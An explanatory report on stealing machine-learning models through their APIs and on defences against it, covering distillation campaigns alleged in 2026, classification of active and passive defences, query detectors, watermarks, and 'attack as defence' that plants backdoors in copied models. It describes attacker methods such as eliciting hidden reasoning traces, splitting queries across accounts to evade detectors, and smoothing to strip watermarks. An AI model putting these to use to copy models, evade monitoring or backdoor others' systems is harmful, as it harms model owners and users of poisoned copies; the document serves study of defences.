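# Active and passive defences against machine-learning model theft, and "attack as defence"

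## How can a model be stolen through its own answers?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to fit examples. Companies that train valuable models usually keep the weights private and sell access instead. A customer sends an input over the internet and receives an answer, such as a label for a photograph or a page of text. Model extraction means using that access to copy the model, by collecting its answers and training a second model to reproduce them.

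Owners respond with passive or active defences. Passive defences detect the copying or prove it afterwards. Active defences change the answers or make them harder to get, so that copying works less well. Some researchers propose going further by returning answers that damage the copy or plant hidden behaviour in it. They call this "attack as defence".

### From queries to a copy

The original model is called the victim model, and the copy is the substitute model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that needs only the API, the interface through which any customer's programs can use the model. For example, a company might sell a model that sorts animal photographs. The copier gathers inputs, say 50,000 unlabelled animal photographs from the web, and sends each one to the API at the usual price per query. The copier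 stores each photograph with the answer it received, then trains a new model on these pairs until its answers come close to the stored ones. In symbols, if f is the victim and x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, the copier looks for a substitute g that makes the sum of ℓ(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)) small, where ℓ measures how far apart two answers are.

The copier never sees the weights of f and doesn't need to know how the company designed it. The copier pays for queries and a training run, but avoids the company's spending on labelling photographs and trying designs that failed. The copier can also work in rounds. After a first training run, the copier looks for photographs for which the substitute rates two animals about equally likely, and sends f more like them. Zhao and colleagues note that this reduces the total number of queries, which helps anyone who has a small budget or wants to go unnoticed.

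The training step, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is called distillation and has a history of legitimate use. Techzine, a technology news site, traces it to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his team found that a small classifier could retain much of a larger model's knowledge by training on labels the larger model had produced. Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers introduced the terms "teacher" and "student" for the two models in 2015. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face distilled Google's language model BERT into DistilBERT, which was 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster and reached 97 percent of BERT's performance. In October 2024, OpenAI gave developers instructions for distilling its models through its API. Extraction uses the same method without the owner's permission, which AI companies call adversarial or illicit distillation.

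### What the probabilities add

How much a copier gains from each query depends on the form of the answer. Some classifiers return only the winning class, a hard label. Others return a soft label, which gives a probability for every class. Suppose the classes are dog, wolf and fox, and the victim model returns the soft label (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) for a photograph of a husky. The hard label would be "dog", which the copier would write as (1, 0, 0) for training.

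Suppose the untrained substitute starts at one third for each class. Under cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, the gradient for each class's score is the substitute's probability minus the target's. Training lowers the score if this difference is positive and raises it if negative. With the hard label the differences are (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33), so training raises dog and lowers wolf and fox equally. With the soft label they are (−0.37, 0.08, 0.28), so training still raises dog but lowers fox more than three times as strongly as wolf. From one photograph, the substitute has learned that this animal looks much more like a wolf than a fox, which the label "dog" alone does not show. Training on the soft label stops changing the scores once the substitute also outputs (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), whereas training on the hard label keeps raising the probability of dog towards 1, above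 the victim's 0.70.

Soft labels help the copier greatly when the model is very simple. In a linear classifier with d input features, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is a linear function of the input with d + 1 unknown coefficients. Each soft label gives one equation for each such ratio, so d + 1 suitable queries let the copier solve for the victim's behaviour exactly, apart from rounding. A hard label only shows which side of a boundary the input is on, so the copier has to find the boundary by trial and error. Large neural networks can't be solved with such simple algebra, but the copier still learns more from each query that returns probabilities, and can compensate for missing probabilities only by making more queries.

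Copiers also differ in what they want from the copy. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the right answer. Fidelity, as Zhao and colleagues use the term, is how closely the substitute matches the original, including its mistakes. Suppose the victim labels 90 of 100 test photographs correctly. A substitute that also gets 90 right, but gets ten different ones wrong, is equally accurate but agrees with the victim on only 80. One that repeats all 100 of the victim's answers has the same accuracy and perfect fidelity. A firm that wants a rival product needs accuracy and has no use for the victim's errors. Fidelity matters more to someone planning to attack the victim, because they can search the copy for inputs that fool it and then try them on the original.

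### Language models and their reasoning

A language model takes prompts instead of photographs and answers in text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token in a stored answer is therefore a hard label for what follows the preceding text, and an answer of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand labels.

Copiers seldom want the whole range of what a model can do. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) alleges that three Chinese laboratories concentrated on the most distinctive abilities of Anthropic's language model, Claude: coding, using software tools, and agentic reasoning, which means planning long tasks and carrying them out step by step. Copiers can also use a model's answers as more than text to imitate. The report alleges that one of the laboratories, DeepSeek, had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. This grading provides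 scores for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

Reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer, are especially valuable to copiers. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, and a student model that trains on the number alone gets little help with the next problem. The trace contains the steps, including false starts and checks. OpenAI calls the traces it withholds from users "protected reasoning", and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says they can reveal information that the final answer leaves out and help others reproduce the model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the broader claim that general reasoning ability affects performance on almost every task, so a copier who captures it also improves in areas the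 harvested exchanges barely touch. The company says its own research found this even for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. Anthropic has an interest in this claim and is describing its own experiments, but the finding fits the way reasoning carries over from one subject to another.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show their models' full reasoning, as Techzine reports, and copiers now try to make the models write it into the visible answer. Anthropic described one laboratory that sent more than twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique for drawing out Claude's reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the laboratory then built a larger campaign on those that worked.

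Extraction is a separate problem from theft of the weight files. A thief with the files has the model itself and doesn't need to train a copy. Weight files can be stolen like any other valuable file, through a break-in, a stolen password or a dishonest employee, and the protections are mostly those of ordinary computer security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a 2024 case in which the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Extraction requires no such access. OpenAI says the operators it accused of harvesting its protected reasoning worked through exchanges with the models, without breaking its encryption, compromising a database or reaching stored conversations.

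### Why there is no clean solution

A model's owner cannot simply withhold the answers a copier needs, because paying customers need them too. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt it says it received repeatedly, which casts Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for insights grounded in real data and backed by complete, transparent reasoning. Any consultant might send such a prompt, and Anthropic found it suspicious only because tens of thousands of variations came from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. Even volume is weak evidence by itself, because large companies with heavy automated workloads can produce some of the same signals, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out.

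In some cases, the questions used to copy a model come from honest customers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so proxy services resell it there. According to Anthropic, the operators of these services often save their customers' exchanges with American models without telling them, and laboratories buy the transcripts for training. Nothing in the questions could identify the copier, because the customers who typed them simply wanted the answers.

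An owner can exploit partial differences between customers and copiers. Many customers of a classifier use only the top class, while a copier wants the probabilities. Customers also usually ask far fewer questions than copiers. Neither difference is reliable, so a defence based on either will inconvenience some customers and miss some copiers.

The owner does have one advantage, because the copier trains on data that the owner writes. This lets the owner use data poisoning, which is usually an attacker's technique. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data so that the resulting model learns something its trainer did not intend. The corruption may simply make the model worse, or it may install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a photograph or an odd phrase in a prompt.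 Without the trigger the model performs normally, so routine tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. A copier with millions of stored answers can hardly check each one by hand either.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

American AI companies made a series of public accusations in 2026, and the figures in them are the companies' own counts. In February, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax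 redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic then made a larger accusation against Alibaba, whose laboratory develops the Qwen models. In a letter of 10 June seen by Reuters, it alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Anthropic was asking the US government for help, and Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Fortune* that existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. By September Anthropic had raised its claim to over 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added. The June claim averages roughly 640,000 exchanges a day and the September claim about 1.6 million. Either the traffic grew sharply after the letter or Anthropic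 later linked more accounts to Alibaba.

Other companies reported smaller numbers, partly because they counted more narrowly. Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that sought the reasoning traces of its Gemini models, according to TechInformed. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, sent by over 4,000 users around a surge on 24 and 25 July. It linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the activity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and was unsure whether a single actor was behind them all.

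The US government has sided with the companies. In an advisory of 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, eSecurity Planet reported. The ministry had made the same argument in July about Kimi K3, a Moonshot model. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the July statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Its introduction notes that the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Moonshot also denied in July that it had made Kimi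 K3 by distillation. Techzine has little sympathy for the accusers, who trained their own models on other people's work without asking.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the claim about that model. A later allegation, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on outputs of OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, rests largely on anonymous sources. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no one has independently published server logs, account records or training data that support it, and that similar outputs alone do not prove that one company trained on another's answers.

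The counts also measure traffic rather than success in copying a model. Some exchanges may have yielded no reasoning trace, or the copier may have discarded them before training. Anthropic answers that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, Axios reported. The public figures make large-scale harvesting plausible but don't show how much of any rival model came from it.

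## What do "active" and "passive" mean, and why do researchers draw the line differently?

Researchers divide defences against model extraction into active and passive, but they disagree about which defences belong in each group. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), a paper on models in military communication systems, classes watermarking as passive and runtime attack detection as active. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HoneypotNet*, call both passive. Papers often add that active defences prevent theft while passive ones only record it. A reader who assumes the labels mean the same thing in every paper may therefore expect a query detector to do something its designers never intended.

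### The published schemes

*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) drew an early version of the distinction. Its abstract describes existing defences as passive and gives the example of truncating the prediction, which might mean returning the top class without its probabilities. The paper's own defence, which it calls active, alters the probabilities so that a copy trained on them performs badly. Both defences change what the querier receives, so the contrast is between withholding information and supplying misleading information.

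*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) divides defences into four classes. Active defences alter the model's answers to spoil the copier's training, while passive ones truncate answers or try to detect an attack. Reactive defences, such as watermarks, prove a theft after it has happened. The paper calls its own proposal, proof of work, "pro-active", because it makes the querier's computer solve a puzzle before it can read the answer. The classes make most sense when compared by the burden each imposes. Altering answers reduces accuracy, detection requires the owner to store records on each user, and proof of work uses the querier's computing time. But the paper uses the terms inconsistently, since it elsewhere describes proof of work as "the first active defense strategy" to leave the model's accuracy intact.

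*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviews more than a hundred papers on attacks and defences. It calls a defence reactive if it responds to an attack and pro-active if it tries to prevent one. Watermarks and query monitors are reactive under this definition, and altered answers are pro-active. The review classes proof of work as monitoring, and therefore as reactive, presumably because the difficulty of the puzzle depends on a running estimate of how much each user has learned. The paper that proposed proof of work calls it pro-active.

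*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) separates real-time defences from those that work after the theft, and applies "active" and "passive" only to the real-time group. Watermarks work after the theft, so they are neither. Passive defences monitor queries and active ones perturb the model's output, but the paper's table of active methods includes an entry for "Adam et al." from 2022. Since the table also lists Tribhuvanesh Orekondy by first name, this is apparently Adam Dziedzic's proof of work, which doesn't perturb the output.

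*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses "passive" only for watermarks and fingerprints (existing traits of a model that its copies tend to share). It describes active defences as falsifying answers or lengthening the time a query takes, but its list of them includes PRADA, a detector that checks whether the distances between a user's queries follow a normal distribution and does not itself falsify or delay answers.

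Two papers from 2026 draw the line in more similar places. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, call prevention active, and verification and detection passive. Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, work on graph neural networks, which take networks of linked items as input. They call a defence passive if it leaves the way the model answers unchanged, and active if it changes the answers or the access to them. Zhao and colleagues use neither word in naming their four classes: detection, ownership verification, prevention and frameworks that combine them.

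The table shows where each scheme places four common kinds of defence. A dash means that the scheme does not place that kind.

| Work | Query detection | Altered answers | Slower or costlier queries | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziedzic and colleagues | passive | active, but passive if only truncated | pro-active | reactive |
| Oliynyk and colleagues | reactive | pro-active | reactive | reactive |
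| Yao and colleagues | passive | active | active, apparently | post-theft |
| Chen and colleagues | active, by example | active | active | passive |
| Wang and colleagues | passive | active | active | passive |
| Zhao and colleagues | detection | prevention | prevention | ownership verification |
| Wang and Luan | passive | active | – | passive, with one exception |
| Wen and colleagues | passive | active | active | passive |

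The schemes classify altered answers in nearly the same way. They differ most on proof of work, and even a single paper can classify it inconsistently. Wang and colleagues list it as active in their comparison table, but their discussion of earlier work groups it with query detection because both log users' queries.

Some of the variation comes from what each paper is proposing. Chen and colleagues, who propose an active defence, define passive defences as ones that come too late. Yao and colleagues propose a passive defence and object that active ones make answers less useful and fail where the API returns only hard labels. Dziedzic's group and the HoneypotNet group each put their own method in a separate class. This isn't dishonest, since a related-work section is meant to show what a new method adds, but it makes the categories unreliable for comparing methods across papers.

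### Five questions behind two words

Most of the disagreement arises because researchers use "active" to answer different questions about a defence. One question is whether the defence changes the model's outputs, which an owner can easily check by comparing the outputs the model computed with those users received. Wen's group relies on this test for passive defences but has to add a second test for active ones, because a rate limit reduces the number of outputs without changing any of them.

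Classifying defences by when they act gives a different division, and researchers use its terms just as inconsistently. Dziedzic's group calls a defence reactive if it works after the theft is complete. In *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a reactive defence alters answers during the theft, once it has detected an attack, and a proactive defence alters them all the time. Some defences also span more than one stage. In *MISLEADER* (2025), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues train replacement models against a simulated copier before any real one appears, but the replacements affect a copy only once someone starts querying them. Similarly, an owner plants a watermark before or during the copying and looks for it afterwards.

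Defences also differ in whether they have to identify the copier, and *D-ADD* (2025) divides them on this point alone. A defence that alters everyone's answers has to keep the alterations small, because honest customers receive them too, and *D-ADD* finds that this leaves little protection, especially against copiers who use only hard labels. A defence that alters only suspicious answers can alter them heavily, but it works only as well as it detects copiers. *T2S* (2026) points out that most such detectors assume a copier's queries look less like the model's training data than a customer's do, and that telling the two apart is hard in practice. Cheng's group thinks the assumption is getting weaker, since large models now train on broad public data and copiers can collect similar data themselves. *HoneypotNet* assumes that nobody can tell a copier's queries from a customer's.

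Defences also differ in where they take effect. A rate limit acts on the owner's service by restricting how many answers each account gets. A backdoor has no noticeable effect there but changes how the substitute model behaves after the copier has trained it. Wang and colleagues refer to this difference when they say their approach attacks the substitute, "unlike traditional active or passive defenses".

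Defences also differ in whether the user can see them. This matters a good deal to customers but gets little attention in the published schemes. A user who runs into a rate limit knows it exists and can ask for a higher one, but if the model's owner quietly alters the output probabilities, the user has no reason to complain and may keep relying on them. *Efficient Defense* comes close to this point when it objects that large perturbations hurt a model's transparency.

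The next table compares eight defences on these five questions. "During" means while the copier is collecting answers. The entries describe the usual form of each defence, and some would differ for other variants.

| Defence | Does it change the answer? | When does it act? | Must it identify the copier? | Where does its effect land? | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | No | During | No | On the service: fewer answers per account | Yes |
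| Query detection | No | During | Yes | On the service: an alert to the owner | No |
| Rounding | Yes | During | No | On the service: less detail for everyone | Yes |
| Random noise | Yes | During | Only if the owner wants to spare other users | On the service, and weakly on the copy | Rarely |
| Proof of work | No | During | No, but it must tell accounts apart | On the service: more computing per answer | Yes |
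| Watermarking | Sometimes, for a few queries | Planted before or during, checked after | No, but the owner must find a suspect model | On the copy, as evidence | Rarely |
| Hidden reasoning traces | Yes, by leaving a part out | During | No | On the service: nobody gets the full trace | Yes |
| Planted backdoor | Yes | Planted during, set off after | No | On the copy, as hidden behaviour | Rarely |

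Rate limits and rounding match in most columns because both are done openly and apply to everyone, but only rounding changes the answer. Noise and a backdoor both change the answer unseen, and a customer who received one of each could hardly tell them apart. They differ in the owner's purpose in choosing the numbers. Hiding a reasoning trace belongs with rounding and truncation because the remaining text is what the model wrote and the user can see that something is missing.

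### Cases that fit two classes

Oliynyk and colleagues describe DAWN as a watermark in which the owner gives wrong answers to a small number of queries and later checks whether a suspect model has learned those errors. They classify it as detection, while Wang and Luan classify it as a passive defence. It would be active under the test used by Wen's group, because it changes the model's behaviour.

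The scale and purpose of a change are a better guide to whether a defence is active than the mere fact that something changed. Suppose an owner alters 50 of the 50,000 answers a copier receives, or one in a thousand. The copy loses almost no accuracy, because the other 49,950 answers are as good for training as before, but the owner now has 50 errors that an independently trained model would be unlikely to share in full. This watermark provides evidence of copying but hardly hinders it. If the owner altered enough answers to make the copy noticeably worse, the same technique would become an obstacle to copying. Wang and Luan class a similar technique as active. Their "active watermarking" fine-tunes the victim model to embed signals that degrade the clone, and it is the exception in their row of the first table.

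Researchers disagree more about how to classify detectors that trigger false answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, built one that looks for queries unlike the model's training data and answers them incorrectly. Dziedzic's group calls this defence active and *Efficient Defense* calls it reactive. Wang and Luan class what appears to be the same method as passive, under "detection-and-response". *Model-Guardian* (2025) lists Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence as active, but its definition of passive defences, as ones that spot abnormal queries and then take further measures, would fit it just as well.

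Such a system can be treated as two defences joined together: a passive detector, which would leave the copier's data untouched if run alone, and an active defence, the false answer. Oliynyk's group likewise describes a reactive monitor that triggers a pro-active defence. They see this as a benefit because constantly altering answers would make the service worse for customers even when nobody was stealing anything. The whole system counts as active whenever the response reaches the copier's training data.

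The same reasoning applies to a detector that leads to a ban. Yao and colleagues count interrupting the attack as passive defence, but Wen and colleagues describe their system, ADAGE, as a step towards active defence for graph models. ADAGE monitors queries and blocks those that look like extraction. Strictly speaking, the ban is active because it makes further answers harder to get, but the monitoring that led to it is not.

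Some triggered defences vary the strength of their response instead of making a yes-or-no decision about who is a thief. GraphRP, which Wen's group proposes, compares each incoming graph with learned examples of normal input and computes a number α between 0 and 1. The model answers normally when α is near 0 and strongly distorts its answer when α is near 1. GraphRP keeps no record of who sent earlier queries, so its response depends only on the current query. A customer who sends an unusual graph would therefore get a distorted answer, while a copier who sends ordinary graphs would get good ones. A false positive in this kind of defence can be mild or severe, and the customer may never learn of it.

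### The usage from here on

This report calls a defence passive if it detects or proves extraction without making the model's answers less useful for training, and active if it changes the answers or makes them harder to get. Query detection and most watermarks are therefore passive. Rate limits, rounding, noise, proof of work, hidden reasoning traces and planted backdoors are active. Wen's group uses the terms in a similar way, except that here a handful of altered answers doesn't make a watermark active. "Active defence" also has a separate meaning in cybersecurity and law, which matters for the question of hacking back.

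The definition counts truncation, which shortens the list of probabilities an API returns, as active because the owner does it to withhold material that a copier would have trained on. Orekondy's and Dziedzic's groups called it passive, presumably because the owner only reveals less. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) calls truncation the simplest defence of its kind and notes that OpenAI and AI21 Studio were then using it in their APIs, cutting the list to a small fraction of its full length. If truncation were passive, hiding a reasoning trace would be too, which would put companies' most familiar obstacle to distillation in the same class as keeping a log file.

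Attack as defence is an active defence in which the owner designs answers to harm or backdoor the substitute model. HoneypotNet presents it as a third kind of defence, alongside active and passive, and its comparison table credits only its own method with a counter-attack. The method is new in one respect, since the paper describes it as the first defence to plant a backdoor in the substitute model. But like noise, it reaches the copier through altered probabilities in an ordinary answer. It differs from noise in where the owner intends the effect to occur, and a third class would obscure how much the two have in common. Wang and Luan likewise write that a backdoor planted in this way can serve as an active defence.

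The earlier husky photograph shows what "built to harm" adds. The victim model's unaltered output was 0.70 for dog, 0.25 for wolf and 0.05 for fox. If the owner adds random noise, each output is slightly wrong, but the errors point in different directions and largely cancel over thousands of photographs. Suppose the owner instead swaps the two smaller numbers and returns 0.70 for dog, 0.05 for wolf and 0.25 for fox. A customer who only wants the top class still gets "dog". But a substitute that starts at one third for each class will lower its wolf score in proportion to 0.28 and its fox score in proportion to only 0.08, which is the reverse of what the unaltered output would cause. If the owner does this for every husky, the substitute learns to score fox above wolf for huskies, which is the error the owner chose.

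By this standard, the category is wider than the HoneypotNet group draws it. *Prediction Poisoning* alters probabilities to misdirect the copier's training, and QUEEN tries to make the copy train in reverse, which Chen's group itself calls a counterattack. Both fit the definition, though they aim only to make the copy less accurate. A backdoor goes further because it lets the owner control the copy's output after the copier has put it to use. Keeping them all in one category makes sense, but the possible harm varies a great deal within it.

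Attacking a copy is harder to distinguish from watermarking it, because some watermarks are backdoors. The owner trains the model to give a preset response to a few unusual inputs, and a copy that gives the same response can be traced to the original. HoneypotNet's backdoor can prove ownership in this way, and the paper presents this as a benefit in addition to disrupting the copy. The same backdoor, producing the same altered answers, is a watermark if the owner uses it only as evidence in court, and an attack if the owner plants it to make the copy fail for its users.

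## What can an owner achieve by watching for theft and proving it afterwards?

An owner who leaves the model's answers unchanged can still try to detect copying while it happens, or gather evidence afterwards that a rival's model is a copy. Detection can stop an extraction early, but only if the copier's queries differ from customers' queries in some way the owner can measure. To gather evidence afterwards, the owner needs a suspect model to test.

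### Measuring the distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed what they believed was the first general method for detecting the extraction of neural networks. PRADA keeps a record for each client and examines how far apart that client's queries are, rather than judging each query on its own.

When a client sends a photograph to a classifier, PRADA finds the closest earlier photograph from the same client that the model assigned to the same class. It measures the distance between them by squaring the difference at every pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W, which is close to 1 if the distances follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution and falls as they depart from it. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold set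 by the owner.

Distances between random points in a bounded space are nearly normally distributed, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between ordinary customers' queries to follow roughly the same pattern. Many copiers at the time had few real photographs and made more by altering each one by a fixed amount. The altered photographs lie at similar distances from their originals, so the distances cluster around a few values and W, which measures how close the distribution is to normal, falls.

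On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA detected one such attack after 120 queries, about 20 after the copier had switched from real images to artificial ones. None of the simulated customers set off an alarm. On a traffic-sign model, at the threshold that avoided all false alarms, PRADA missed an attack devised in the same paper, because the attack's larger steps produced natural-looking distances. A stricter threshold caught the attack after 440 queries with 0.1 percent false alarms, but that rate excludes one simulated client, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, which set off many alarms. The abstract's claim of "no false positives" therefore holds only for attacks that other researchers had already published.

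A copier who has plenty of real photographs doesn't need to make artificial ones. Yao and colleagues tested PRADA on traffic signs in batches of 500 queries. It flagged 97 percent of batches from two attacks that alter images, but none from Knockoff, an attack that sends real photographs from another collection. It also flagged 9 percent of ordinary batches. Their own detector, FDINET, measures how far the victim model's internal representation of each query is from those of typical training images. It flagged every Knockoff batch in the same test. However, they had trained FDINET on other images from the collection that the simulated copier used, so it might do worse against a copier with a different source.

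A copier can also get around PRADA by splitting queries between accounts. The test needs more than 100 distances, so a copier could avoid it by sending 50,000 queries from 500 accounts, 100 from each. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts defeat the method. They estimate that a copier with one account would need at least three to ten dummy queries for every useful one to hide the pattern.

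FDINET also compares accounts in pairs, assuming that accounts working on the same extraction send similar queries. Yao and colleagues report over 91 percent accuracy in a simulation of 100 accounts, 2 to 20 of them colluding. But every account in the simulation sent 50,000 queries, which is enough for a whole extraction in many experiments. A copier uses many accounts to keep the number of queries from each one low, and the simulation did not test that case.

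### Judging language-model traffic in windows

PRADA works badly on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested PRADA in its original form on language-model queries. It did no better than chance, flagging 49.0 percent of the attackers' streams and 51.6 percent of the ordinary ones.

Their own detector checks a window of 1,500 requests at a time. A sentence encoder turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares the window with earlier customer traffic using maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose the similarity of two requests runs from 0 to 1. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the window, plus the average within the earlier traffic, minus twice the average between the two. If all three averages are 0.20, the result is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40,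 or zero. If the requests in the window are unusually like each other (0.30) and less like the earlier traffic (0.15), it is 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.30, or 0.20.

The detector sets its alarm threshold by calculating the discrepancy between many pairs of ordinary batches and taking the value that 95 percent of those discrepancies fall below. The owner therefore needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what queries the next copier will send.

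Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries came from research datasets such as film reviews, news stories and chatbot conversations. The detector flagged every window that contained only attack queries, and it wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of the normal windows. It caught 93.7 percent of windows in which a tenth of the queries were attacks, and 59.0 percent when the share fell to a twentieth.

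The detector works much better with larger windows. On five of the pairings, when one-twentieth of the requests in a window were attack queries, it caught 74.4 percent of windows holding 1,500 requests but only 1.2 percent of those holding 100. The accounts described in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba averaged roughly 1,150 exchanges each over more than six weeks, too few to fill a single 1,500-request window. An owner would have to pool accounts, which mixes the copier's requests with those of customers unless the owner can tell which accounts belong together. The detector uses only the text of requests, but a company can also use timing and account records to link accounts.

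An attacker who adapts to the detector can lower the detection rate, but may get a less accurate copy. In a test on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who picked queries that resembled normal traffic. When 5 percent of the queries in a window were attacks, detection fell from 84 to 70 percent, and the copy's accuracy fell from 76.4 to 67.4 percent. They tried only two such strategies and expect that a more determined attacker could do better.

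The false-positive rate of 0.3 percent is probably optimistic for a real service. In each pairing, the normal windows came from the same dataset as the traffic that set the threshold, but a real customer usually has narrower interests than the customer base as a whole. A hospital's 1,500 requests might nearly all be about medicine, and the detector would rate them as unusual, just as it does a copier's, because it measures how far traffic departs from the norm rather than intent. On a large service, even a low error rate affects many honest users.

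The method also depends on reference traffic that is free of attack queries. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5 percent of this traffic with attack queries, false alarms rose to 62.7 percent. An owner who starts monitoring after a large extraction has begun may have no clean traffic to compare with.

### From a planted answer to a statistical test

Early watermarks relied on preset responses to a few secret trigger images. They work if a thief takes the weights, but they did little against extraction, in which the thief only queries the model and trains a substitute on its answers. The thief never sends the secret images, so the substitute has little chance to learn the preset responses.

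*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) solved this by making triggers out of the copier's own queries. The owner puts each incoming photograph and a secret key through a hash function, which produces a 256-bit number that looks random. The first half of the number determines whether the owner plants a wrong answer. For a rate of one in a thousand, for example, the owner plants one whenever this half falls in the lowest thousandth of its range. The second half determines how the owner shuffles the highest probabilities in the answer so that another class ranks first. The same photograph always gets the same answer, whoever sends it, so a copier can't expose the watermark by repeating a query.

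In the earlier example of 50 altered answers out of 50,000, the owner stores the 50 photographs with the planted labels and the name of the account. The copier can't tell these answers from the others, so they train on all of them, and the substitute memorises the 50 errors. If a suspect model later goes on sale, a judge or an independent expert sends it the 50 photographs and counts how often it returns the planted labels.

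The owner then tests this count against the null hypothesis, the assumption that the suspect model was trained independently. If an independent model gave the planted label one time in ten, it would match about 5 of the 50, and the probability of it matching 20 or more would be about one in 40 million. A suspect that matches 45 is almost certainly a copy, provided the one-in-ten rate is right. That rate may be too low, because DAWN shuffles the most likely classes, and an independent model could make the same mistake on an ambiguous photograph. The owner can check the rate by running the same 50 photographs through several models that had no contact with the victim model.

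The 2021 review *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* reports that in tests of DAWN on digits, traffic signs and everyday objects, copies reproduced between 92 and 99 percent of the wrong labels DAWN had planted. DAWN doesn't try to distinguish customers from copiers, so customers receive wrong labels too. Szyller and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at between 0.03 and 0.5 percent.

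DAWN is vulnerable to a smoothing attack, in which the copier sends several slightly altered versions of each photograph and trains on the average answer. Averaging dilutes an isolated wrong answer. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Honeytrace*, ran this attack against a DAWN-protected model that identifies 200 species of bird, and only 0.24 percent of the triggers still worked in the copy.

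### Watermarks that survive extraction

*Neural Honeytrace*, a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, spreads its signal over many answers, so averaging removes less of it. The owner registers a set of trigger images, each spliced together from two ordinary ones, and chooses a target class. For each query, the system compares the victim model's internal representations of the query and the triggers to calculate a similarity s between 0 and 1. It then shifts the answer towards the target class by a weight of s raised to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, a query with a similarity of 0.9 gets an answer that is 81 percent target and 19 percent original, while one with a similarity of 0.2 gets only 4 percent target. The system also switches the whole label at random, more often for queries similar to the triggers, so that a copier who uses only hard labels still picks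 up the pattern.

The copier never sees a trigger, but the substitute learns to give the target class a higher probability the more an image resembles one. When the owner later gives it a real trigger, it tends to output the target class. This behaviour is a backdoor, which the owner uses only to identify the copy, by counting responses in a test. Xu and colleagues don't propose triggering it against the copy's users.

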